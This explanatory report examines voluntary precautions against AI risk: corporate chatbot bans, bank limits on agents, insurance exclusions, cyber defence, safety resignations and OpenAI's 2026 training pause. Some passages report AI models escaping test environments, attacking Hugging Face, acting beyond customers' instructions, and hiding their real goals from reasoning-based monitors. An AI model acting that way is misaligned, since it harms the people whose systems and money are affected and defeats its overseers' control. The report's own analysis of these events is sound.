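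The first experiment, with 993 American parents, also tested the effect of a warning. All of them read that AI helps students with writing and language tasks while they are using it. About half also read that high school students with access to a chatbot later scored nearly 20% lower on a quantitative reasoning test taken without it. On average, the warned parents came to believe that AI would damage such skills, while the others still expected it to improve them. The warning made almost no difference to what parents would pay, but it increased the share who would prefer that no student could use AI, which was 57% among warned parents and 44% among the rest.

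The parents were warned about a harm to their own children, which they could have avoided by not buying the subscription. They therefore had more reason to take precautions on their own than people do with loss of control over AI, which no household can avoid alone. Yet Bursztyn and colleagues found that the parents responded by supporting a collective rule rather than by changing their own behaviour. Among those who favoured a ban but let their child use AI, the most common kind of reason given in open-ended answers was the fear that non-users would fall behind, which about a fifth mentioned.

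The study has some gaps. Most of the teenagers already had free AI tools, so the prices for a premium subscription measure demand for more AI rather than willingness to quit. Only half of the people who reached the question about how the payment worked answered it correctly, and the rest could not continue. In the second experiment, which didn't mention AI's benefits, the warning reduced demand somewhat more. The parents said whether they favoured a ban but, unlike the students asked about TikTok, did not put a price on it, so the size of any trap is unknown.

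College students seem to feel the same pressure. *NoAIphobia* (Dolan, 2026) describes research linking their dependence on AI to fears of falling behind classmates and of being judged for using it.

A trap can also form without any such fear. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann and Akçay (2026) build a model in which people adopt AI because it makes them more productive. As AI-written material spreads, developers train new AI models on it, and those models become less accurate and less varied. Everyone ends up worse off, even though each person's choice is sensible. This is a theoretical result about one possible mechanism, not a measurement of what has happened.

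Fear of falling behind probably matters most where people compete. In Pew's February survey, 38% of employed adults used chatbots for work. Someone whose colleagues use them to finish reports in half the time may feel unable to stop. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe isn't competing with anyone and probably uses it only because it's convenient.

Where people feel pressure to use AI, each new user can make it harder for others to abstain. During the pandemic in 2020, by contrast, people who stayed home made it easier for others to do the same, because there was less to go out for. A worried employee would lose less by giving up AI if the whole office did so together, but the first person to stop would have to do it while coworkers still used AI.

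### The boycott of February and March 2026

Some people did stop using ChatGPT at the end of February 2026, but because of a military contract rather than an accident. The US Department of War had demanded that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes", potentially including surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

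Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* that the deal was worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it included the core safeguards Anthropic had asked for. Angry users spread the slogan "Cancel ChatGPT" and posted guides to deleting an account and switching to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

A campaign to boycott ChatGPT on political grounds had begun before the deal. *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a forum post, quotes an argument based on the Montgomery bus boycott, which targeted one bus company in one city rather than segregation everywhere. The post suggests that a boycott might be worth supporting even with a 5% chance of harming or reforming OpenAI, because people would give up so little by joining.

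*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives Sensor Tower's figures for the first few days. On Saturday, February 28, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before. Over the four days to March 3, they averaged three times their level in the previous month. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, doubling in two days. On March 2, Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

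The effect on ChatGPT's audience was much smaller. Daily users in the United States fell by 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but people may use a work tool less at weekends. Compared with the week before, the number was down by only 2%. Website visits fell more, and on Sunday were 17% lower than a week earlier. Uninstalls can rise steeply without much effect on the total number of users because few people delete an app on a normal day, and some of those who deleted ChatGPT may hardly have been using it.

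Many of the people who left seem to have switched to another chatbot rather than stopped using AI. Lee's figures don't follow individuals, so they can't show how many. Claude's daily US users rose by about 27% from Friday to Sunday. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's, and if that ratio also held in the United States, the newcomers to Claude amounted to less than half a percent of ChatGPT's audience. Others who left may have chosen Google's Gemini, whose downloads also rose a little, or used AI less for a few days. Some of Claude's newcomers weren't leaving ChatGPT in protest, since Claude's downloads had begun to jump on Friday, before OpenAI announced its deal.

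Switching from ChatGPT to Claude took a few minutes, and Claude could do much the same work, so boycotters gave up little and didn't have to fall behind anyone. Quitting AI altogether would have been a far greater sacrifice. The boycott therefore suggests that many people will act on principle when they lose almost nothing by it, but it is poor evidence that they would give up something they rely on.

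It is uncertain how long the boycott lasted. Uninstalls were still rising on March 3, when Lee's figures end. *The #QuitGPT Movement Explained*, a blog post by the AI vendor AI Magicx, says the peak lasted about ten days and led to 2 to 4 million extra uninstalls. It also says ChatGPT had just over 300 million monthly users at the start of 2026, a third of what OpenAI reported for a single week in February, so its other estimates deserve little confidence. If its uninstall estimate is roughly right, fewer than one in 200 of ChatGPT's weekly users uninstalled the app because of the boycott.

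Any lasting loss of users was too small to stop ChatGPT from growing worldwide. Its reported audience rose from 900 million in February to a billion by August. The people who left may still have left for good and been replaced by new users, but according to AI Magicx, nobody outside the companies knows whether that happened.

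## How companies restrict AI tools and guard against AI-assisted hacking

In early 2023, many managers barred their staff from using chatbots at work. By 2024, 27% of organisations had banned public generative AI tools at least temporarily, according to a figure from the technology company Cisco that OODA Loop cites. The companies acted without a legal order, so these bans count as spontaneous private precaution, even though the employees had no choice.

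### The chatbot bans of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. By January, Amazon was warning employees not to upload confidential information to such services, and in February JPMorgan restricted ChatGPT throughout the bank. On February 24, Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Banks Are Cracking Down on AI-Powered ChatGPT* (2023) reported that Bank of America, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo had recently banned it.

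JPMorgan restricted ChatGPT as part of its controls on other companies' software, not in response to an incident, according to Retail Banker International. Bank of America added ChatGPT to a routine reminder about unauthorised apps such as WhatsApp. Banks must keep records of much of what their staff write, so they already had procedures for blocking unfamiliar software. Using those procedures on ChatGPT caused little disruption, because hardly any bank work depended on a chatbot yet.

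Samsung restricted AI tools after a leak. In spring 2023, its chip division found three cases in which engineers had uploaded sensitive company information to ChatGPT, according to *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023). One employee had reportedly pasted in confidential source code to get help with a faulty database, and another had shared an entire meeting so that the chatbot would write the minutes. Samsung banned such tools at the start of May, just over a month after the first leak, and warned staff that they could lose their jobs for breaking its security rules, according to *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023). It soon clarified that the ban was temporary. Apple restricted AI tools the same month, also over confidential data (Fortune, 2023).

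According to Verdict, Samsung explained in its memo that it was worried because uploaded information stays on another company's servers, where Samsung can't easily retrieve or delete it and other users might see it. OpenAI was also using what people typed to train its models, and it asked users not to share anything sensitive.

All of this concerns harm to the company itself, so the private test applies almost unchanged. Suppose a ban removes a 5% yearly chance of a leak that would cost a company $100 million. The ban is then worth $5 million a year. If the company has 50,000 office staff, that is $100 per employee, or two hours' pay at $50 an hour. The ban makes sense only if a chatbot would save the average employee less than two hours a year. That may well have been true in early 2023, but as chatbots improved, bans cost companies more in lost working time.

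Developers also made leaks of company data less likely. In April 2023 OpenAI said it would stop training on business subscribers' conversations unless they agreed. JPMorgan then took a similar approach with LLM Suite, an in-house platform through which staff could use outside models. NBC DFW's *JPMorgan Chase is giving its employees an AI assistant* reports that the bank gave it to more than 60,000 employees in the summer of 2024, starting with a model from OpenAI. Teresa Heitsenrether, the executive in charge, explained the earlier restriction by saying that the bank's data set it apart from competitors and "we don't want it being used to train the model".

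JPMorganChase's LLM Suite had 200,000 users within eight months, partly because employees wanted it, according to the bank's *LLM Suite named 2025 “Innovation of the Year” by American Banker* (2025). That is almost two-thirds of the bank's workforce, although some may have opened an account and rarely used it.

Samsung took longer, keeping its limits on outside services until June 2026 while encouraging staff to use its own AI platform, Gauss. Its appliance and phone division then allowed ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to Nam's *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (2026). The chip division, where the three leaks had occurred, had not yet set a date. Ten days later, OpenAI announced in *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) that every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea would have access to ChatGPT and Codex, in one of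 OpenAI's largest sales to a business.

The way these bans ended is good evidence that the companies had feared losing their secrets. A promise about data storage and training satisfied JPMorgan, which switched to a safer way of using the same technology. Such a promise would not reassure a manager worried about AI weakening people's judgement, helping to build weapons or escaping human control. About a year after Apple restricted AI tools for its own staff, it announced that it was building OpenAI's models into software for hundreds of millions of its customers' devices. The bans therefore show that companies can act quickly to protect their secrets, but they are weak evidence of how companies would respond to wider dangers from AI.

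### Getting round the rules

Some employees used chatbots without telling anyone. In a survey by the professional social network Fishbowl, which NYSSCPA (2023) cites, 43% of workers had used AI tools for work, and 68% of those had not told their bosses. That makes:

0.43 × 0.68 ≈ 29% of all the workers surveyed

Many of them probably worked for companies that had no rule against it, and people who join a professional network may be keener on new software than their colleagues. But the survey still suggests that an employer can't assume its staff share its caution.

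An engineer who pastes code into a chatbot saves an hour of their own time, while a leak would mostly harm the company. The leak is therefore an externality inside the firm. Samsung dealt with it roughly as a government would, by making a rule and threatening to punish people who broke it. Companies can thus solve a problem that unconnected customers cannot, provided that they can see what their staff are doing.

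Other companies chose to provide a better tool. The hedge fund Citadel negotiated a licence for the whole firm in early 2023, while the big banks were still banning ChatGPT. A licence gives employees less reason to use private accounts in secret and lets the company set terms for how the developer handles company data.

In October 2026, Mills reported that major US banks had found outside AI agents operating in customers' accounts. Usually the customer had given the agent their username and password, which most banks' rules forbid. Some agents seemed to be taking steps the customer had not asked for, and many banks couldn't tell whether instructions came from a customer, an authorised agent or an agent acting on its own.

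Morgan Stanley began blocking outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restricted them. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen any rogue agents on its platforms, so it seems to have acted before suffering any such harm. Most banks allow, or are moving towards allowing, agents that, like budgeting apps, can read account information but can't move money. Bank executives expect customers to keep wanting agents, so the stricter limits may prove as temporary as the chatbot bans.

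Unlike the banks, the customers who handed over their passwords didn't take a simple precaution against an AI risk, even though their own money was at stake. They evidently valued the convenience more, hadn't thought about the risk, or expected the bank to cover any loss.

### Banks and their own agents

The attack on Hugging Face led some banks to examine the agents they had built themselves. Two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Crosman (2026), in *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers*, presented the attack as a warning to banks, although it had not directly affected the financial industry. In November, Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported that several large and mid-sized US banks had responded, some by setting up internal teams to examine their systems. A number of banks were limiting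 what their agents could reach and making harmful behaviour easier to notice and stop.

Banks' restrictions on AI agents are the closest match on record so far to the voluntary distancing of 2020. They meet all five conditions that made precaution likely in the pandemic. A bank can see that one of its agents might misbehave, and it knows how to restrict them. The restrictions protect the bank that pays for them and cost far less than giving up agents altogether. Each bank also has reason to think that its competitors are restricting theirs too.

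An earlier disaster in their own industry could also make it easy for bankers to imagine what a runaway AI agent might do to a bank. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* describes how the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally reactivated an old test program in August 2012, which made millions of mistaken trades, buying high and selling low. Sultan Meghji, a former official at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told American Banker that an AI agent could likewise take a bad action and repeat it a thousand times before anyone noticed.

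Still, the banks' caution was not entirely unprompted. By June 2026, officials from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise banks, were asking about AI in routine examinations. Their questions covered human oversight, outside suppliers and "kill switches" for shutting a system down, according to The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). The officials were gathering information and had not ordered any particular limits, but a bank that expects questions about kill switches has a reason to install one regardless of how dangerous it thinks AI is.

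The effect of an official signal is hard to separate from the effect of the news, as it was with the emergency declaration of March 2020. Nearly all US banks have a supervisor and are exposed to the same news, so there is no obvious comparison group.

In a June survey, 72% of respondents named kill switches or failure reporting as the area in which their bank was least prepared. American Banker's headline overstates this result, since a bank can be least prepared in an area and still have some controls there. Still, banks had evidently not closed the gap by then, despite the examiners' questions. Reuters' sources attributed the later tightening to the incidents at technology companies, so news of those incidents probably had an effect separate from that of the examiners' questions.

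The size of that effect is much harder to determine. Reuters relied on a handful of anonymous sources, and some details came from only one or two of them. Nobody outside the banks can say whether the banks cut their agents' access by 5% or by half.

The new limits mainly protect the banks and the people whose money they hold. They also help outsiders slightly by making a bank's own agents less likely to attack anyone else, but they don't change how OpenAI or any other developer trains and tests its models. The July attack came from a developer's experimental models, and a bank with perfect control over its own agents could still be attacked that way.

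Banks could put some pressure on developers by buying less. One of Reuters' sources said the Hugging Face incident had a "chilling effect" on banks' adoption of the latest models. If many large customers hesitated like this, developers would lose money by neglecting safety. But the source was describing only one industry, and Tredger (2026), in *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros*, found that security and technology professionals thought companies were as enthusiastic about agents as before. Most of those professionals worked for firms that sell software or security services, so they have an interest in saying this. Both accounts are consistent with companies keeping their agents and watching them more closely.

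### What insurers leave out

Insurers have protected themselves by excluding AI risks from some policies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from policies they sell to companies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions for now. Verisk, which writes standard wording for the insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

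Insurers worry most that many clients could suffer a loss at the same time. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130, so it can collect enough in premiums to pay them. Now suppose all 10,000 clients rely on the same AI model, which has a 1% chance each year of failing everywhere at once. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $10 billion in a year when the model fails.

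An insurer therefore has to think about AI failures across a whole economy, unlike any of its clients. But excluding those failures from its policies protects only the insurer. The exclusion moves the loss back to the company that used the model and doesn't make a failure any less likely.

Excluding AI from insurance policies could make companies more careful. A client with full cover has little reason to spend money preventing a loss, unless the insurer inspects its precautions or charges careless clients more. Without cover for AI, a client with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million faces an expected loss of $10,000 a year, and should be willing to pay up to that amount to avoid it. A company that uses agents heavily may respond more to a letter from its insurer than to any news story. The effect is weaker for very large disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns, and is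 absent for harm to strangers who have no legal claim against the company.

### Defending against hackers who use AI

AI-assisted hacking is a danger much more like the virus. Each attack has a particular victim, who often finds out within days or weeks, and the remedies are well known. If companies take precautions unprompted against any danger from AI, they should take them against this one.

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations defend against hackers, had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* describes attackers combining automated tools, originally meant for testing defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The tools worked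 faster and more persistently than people, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness and were noisy enough to detect easily. The agency concluded that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

Good practice includes installing updates promptly, requiring two-step login and closing unused accounts. If these steps would have stopped nearly all the attacks, many victims had evidently not taken them. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, describes a speech in which the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, complained of weaknesses that organisations had "tolerated for far too long". NCSC's *Cyber chief* attributes British organisations' exposure to "tech on the cheap".

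The NCSC's statement is strong evidence that the remedies work, but we can't infer from it how many organisations use them, because an agency that responds to break-ins mostly sees organisations whose defences failed. Suppose 900 of 1,000 companies follow good practice and each have a 0.1% chance of a breach, while the other 100 don't and each have a 20% chance. We would expect about 21 breaches, and good practice would have prevented about 95% of them, even though nine in ten companies were already following it.

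In the past, it may have made sense for a company to tolerate a security flaw. Suppose removing an old flaw costs £10,000 a year in staff time and a breach would cost £1 million. If attackers have a 0.5% chance of finding the flaw in a given year, removing it saves an average of only £5,000 a year, so a company that considers only its own interests leaves it alone. If AI raises that chance to 5%, the average saving rises to £50,000. AI can therefore give companies a selfish reason to protect themselves, just as the spread of the virus gave shoppers a reason to stay home.

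Japan has a count of reported breaches that is somewhat like the county counts of Covid deaths in 2020. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than 7 a day. AI probably played a part in many of the breaches, though nobody has established how many. There may also have been fewer attacks than reports, since many clients of a shared supplier can each report the same break-in.

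Unlike the Australian government in the Medicare case, a Japanese company could see that attacks were increasing while they were still happening. But counts of breaches alone don't show how many companies then improved their defences. Reports could rise steeply even while most companies were taking more care, if attackers were improving faster.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

A company can install an update only after someone has written it. AI has made this a bottleneck by finding flaws in software much faster than people repair them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. The security firm VulnCheck, in a critical review that Infosecurity Magazine covers in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), counted 217 that the ledger marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported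 to the people who maintain the software. The share marked as fixed was therefore:

217 ÷ (217 + 4,866) ≈ 4%

Some of the other reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without anyone updating the ledger, so the true share could be considerably higher. It would still not be surprising if maintainers fell behind, because an AI model can search a program overnight, while a person has to check each report, write a fix and make sure it doesn't break anything else.

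Companies also have weak incentives to fix the open-source software they depend on, much of which volunteers maintain. A volunteer's weekend of repair work may protect thousands of companies that paid nothing for it. Because each company is tempted to leave the work to others, software can remain unsafe even when every company that uses it is worried.

Large suppliers have more staff and more to lose. Horne said in early November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux project, whose operating system runs much of the internet, had repaired more than 1,000 in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks on newly found flaws. AI-assisted attacks had increased since September, but the attackers were mostly exploiting weaknesses that were already known.

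Companies that use the software then have to install each repair. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that the NCSC has told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates. Companies that put them off may be worse off than before the repair was published, since it can show attackers where the flaw is.

### When protection depends on other companies

A careful company can still lose its data through a careless supplier. *Interdependent Security* (2003), by Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal, studies this problem. Its main example is an airline that screens its own passengers' bags but also loads bags from other airlines. In 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Scotland. The bomb was in a suitcase transferred from another airline, so Pan Am could not have stopped it by screening only the bags it checked in itself.

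The model has two companies, and each decides whether to pay for protection. A company without protection has some chance of being breached directly. Either company may also be attacked through an unprotected partner, and its own protection does not stop that. Kunreuther and Heal assume that a company can suffer the loss only once, as with the loss of an aircraft.

Take a loss of 100, a 20% chance of a direct breach and a 20% chance of infection from an unprotected partner. If the partner protects itself, only the direct breach matters, and protection is worth:

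0.2 × 100 = 20

If the partner does not protect itself, there is a 20% chance that the loss will come through the partner anyway. Protection against a direct breach is then useful only in the other 80% of cases:

0.2 × 100 × (1 − 0.2) = 16

Suppose that protection costs 18. Each company's total expected cost, including what it pays for protection, is then:

| | Partner protects | Partner doesn't protect |
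|---|---|---|
| Company protects | 18 | 18 + 20 = 38 |
| Company doesn't protect | 20 | 20 + 0.8 × 20 = 36 |

The company should protect itself if its partner does, since 18 is less than 20, but not if its partner doesn't, since 36 is less than 38. The two companies could therefore end up both protecting themselves or both going unprotected, and in either case neither gains by changing its decision alone. Yet each is 18 better off when both protect themselves than when neither does.

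If protection cost less than 16, each company would protect itself whatever the other did. If it cost more than 20, neither would, although up to a cost of 36 both would be better off if they could agree to do it.

More partners make the problem worse. A company with five unprotected partners, each with a separate 20% chance of infecting it, would find protection worth only:

20 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 6.6

In Kunreuther and Heal's model, a partner's caution makes a company more careful, whereas in Pejó and Biczok's mask example, Bob's caution made Alice less careful. Signs that others are protecting themselves matter a great deal in Kunreuther and Heal's model, because a company's own protection can be a waste of money until they do.

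The result depends on two assumptions that don't always hold in computer security. One is that the loss can happen only once. If hackers can steal from a company through its supplier in March and directly in June, and each theft costs 100, preventing the direct theft is worth 20 whatever the supplier does. The assumption fits better when one theft exposes everything valuable, because a second theft then causes no further loss.

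The other assumption is that protection can't stop an attack that arrives through a partner. Some precautions can, such as limiting which parts of a network a supplier can enter. If a precaution completely blocked both direct attacks and attacks through a partner, it would be worth 36 with an unprotected partner and 20 with a protected one, and companies would again be tempted to rely on each other's caution. Real defences probably include both kinds of precaution, so careless partners may discourage some and encourage others.

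Large customers may be able to break the deadlock without a law. In the example, a company that protects itself first loses 2, because its expected cost rises from 36 to 38, but its partner gains 16. The partner could pay it a little more than 2 to go first, and both would be better off. Protection would then be worth 20 to the partner, so it would protect itself as well. A big bank can do something similar by making security a condition of its contracts. Here, too, supervisors are pressing banks. According to The Daily Record, they have been asking how banks make sure that suppliers and their subcontractors meet the same standards as the bank.

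Precautions against criminals can also give some protection against losing control of AI. An agent that has escaped its developer's tests still needs a way into other companies' computers, and a well-protected company is a harder target. Closing a security flaw resembles staying home in 2020 more than any of the chatbot bans did, because a company that does it only for its own sake also leaves an escaped agent with one fewer place to go. It is less certain how long the familiar precautions will keep working. On December 1, a week after its reassuring statement about good practice, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that the progress of the most advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

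## Researchers who leave AI companies and developers that pause

OpenAI and Anthropic keep training their next models even when banks restrict their AI agents or worried users leave ChatGPT. People inside those companies could reduce the danger at its source, because a researcher can refuse to help build a model and a developer can stop training it. Since 2023 a small number of researchers have resigned over safety, and in 2026 OpenAI twice paused work on some of its most capable models.

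### Who has left, and why

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI. Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton had stopped believing human-level AI was decades away and put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10–20%.

A year later Jan Leike left OpenAI, where he had helped lead research on controlling superintelligence. He complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, left the same month amid disputes over how much priority safety should have. Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned that spring because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticising the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's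 wealth. (OpenAI later said it would not take such shares back.)

Steven Adler, a safety researcher who announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI, said the pace of development terrified him. He added that even a company that wanted to be careful would face rivals willing to cut corners to catch up.

The two best-known departures of February 2026 were less clearly about catastrophe. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, wrote that "the world is in peril". According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*, he meant a series of connected crises, not only AI or bioweapons. He wanted work that better reflected his values. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) adds that he described constant pressure on the safety team to set aside what matters most.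 In the same week, the economist Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because it had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in the New York Times that people had confided in the chatbot about their health and relationships, and that advertising could give the company a reason to exploit what they had shared.

Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic because of the risk of catastrophe. He announced his resignation on September 8, 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He resigned weeks after both companies disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments.

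AI company staff also object to things that have little to do with losing control of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that nearly a thousand employees asked their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. Counting everyone who left or protested "over ethics" would therefore overstate how many acted out of fear of a catastrophe.

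Only a handful of employees have publicly cited safety concerns as their reason for leaving, far fewer than leave through ordinary turnover. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. At OpenAI's rate, about 330 of every 1,000 new employees would leave within two years. Some of those who leave may do so over safety concerns without saying so publicly. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reports that thirteen former OpenAI employees accused AI companies in 2024 of retaliating against people who spoke out. SignalFire's figures predate the incidents of 2026, so they can't show whether those incidents drove more people away.

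### What a resignation achieves

Someone who leaves an AI company is just as exposed to a runaway AI as before. Suppose a resignation lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 1 in 10 million. If each life is valued at $10 million, the lower risk is worth $1 to the person who resigns and $340 million to Americans as a group. If leaving costs $1 million in pay and shares, the person gives up a million times what they gain, even though the benefit to the country far exceeds that cost.

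Whether a resignation lowers the risk from AI depends partly on the job. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so his departure may slow Anthropic down slightly until it finds a replacement. Sharma worked on safeguards. If his successor is less able or less determined, his departure makes the company's models a little more dangerous.

Resignations can also change who is left to object. Suppose that one researcher in ten at a company would speak up about a dangerous shortcut. The chance that a randomly chosen team of ten includes at least one of them is:

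1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If half of these people quit and the company replaces them with less worried researchers, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A researcher who is considering resigning on principle has to weigh that loss against whatever the resignation would achieve.

Resigning from an AI company is mainly useful for informing people outside it. It makes a warning more believable, because someone who only wanted attention could post the same words and keep their salary. Resigning may have been especially expensive in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, because employees who leave usually forfeit their unvested shares.

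By September 13, Coxon's thread had 169 million views (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*), about 28 times as many as Leike's announcement. Within roughly two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. Britain's former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

Coxon's argument was hardly new, and Lichtenberg doubts that its quality explains the difference. By then most Americans opposed the rapid building of data centres, so he had a receptive audience. Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is little evidence of whether he was right. This explanation also means that the next person to resign can't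 count on being heard. Sharma had held a more senior position than Coxon, but his letter drew only about a million views in its first two days.

The replies from Coxon's former colleagues may be better evidence. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Two other Anthropic safety researchers broadly agreed with Coxon's account, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but all four stayed at the company.

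People who think the danger is that great can still have good reasons to stay. If other companies will build superintelligence anyway, a safety researcher may do more good by studying the most capable models, which outsiders can't easily examine, than by campaigning against them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei makes a related argument about Anthropic as a whole. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

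If Amodei is right, scarce researchers can pressure a developer as customers do, by moving to a safer one. Leike did this in 2024 when he left OpenAI for Anthropic. But Amodei benefits when researchers choose Anthropic, and his account doesn't show that competitors adopted anything expensive. Staying inside a company doesn't guarantee influence either. The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring months before the attack on Hugging Face did not get the tests slowed down.

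### The letter from employees

Far more people have signed a statement than have resigned. On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for that attack, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories passed 1,200 within a day or so.

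The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no single company or country can slow things down alone. They blamed "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Leo Gao, a signatory who works at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race.

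This is good evidence that many insiders doubt companies can hold back one at a time. They know the pressures firsthand, and they asked for help from a government that could regulate their own employers. But when staff objected to military uses of AI, they asked the companies themselves to refuse. They apparently thought an employer could turn down a military contract on its own but could not safely fall behind in the race for more capable models.

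Signing the letter took less sacrifice than resigning, however, so it shows less about how strongly people felt. It also took little defiance of management, since the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the idea but said the need to slow down would come "at some point in the future". Executives can look responsible by asking the government for a way to slow AI development while continuing at full speed themselves. The 1,200 signatories are a small minority of the staff at companies the size of Google and Meta, so the letter can't show what most employees think.

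In June, before the attack, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and safeguards, and that companies should not do so alone. But within two months, OpenAI had paused some of its training without waiting for a government.

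### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

OpenAI described its first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026. It said it paused because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. OpenAI later confirmed that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

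Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models on research tasks in which they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to execute code, then reviewed the tasks one by one. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results on tasks, on its latest models intended for release. On August 18 its largest planned run was still on hold, as were many tasks involving Astra. Safety research was to resume first.

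OpenAI did not answer journalists' questions about when the slowdown began, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). If the two-week pause was over by August 18, it must have started by August 4, and OpenAI did not determine that Astra might be Critical until August 7. The attack was therefore probably the more important trigger, although the company may have had some of the evidence about Astra earlier.

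Before resuming, OpenAI added stronger barriers between its models and the internet and expanded its automatic monitoring. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Fortune (2026) points out that the system relies partly on models' written reasoning, which researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found does not always reveal a model's real goals.

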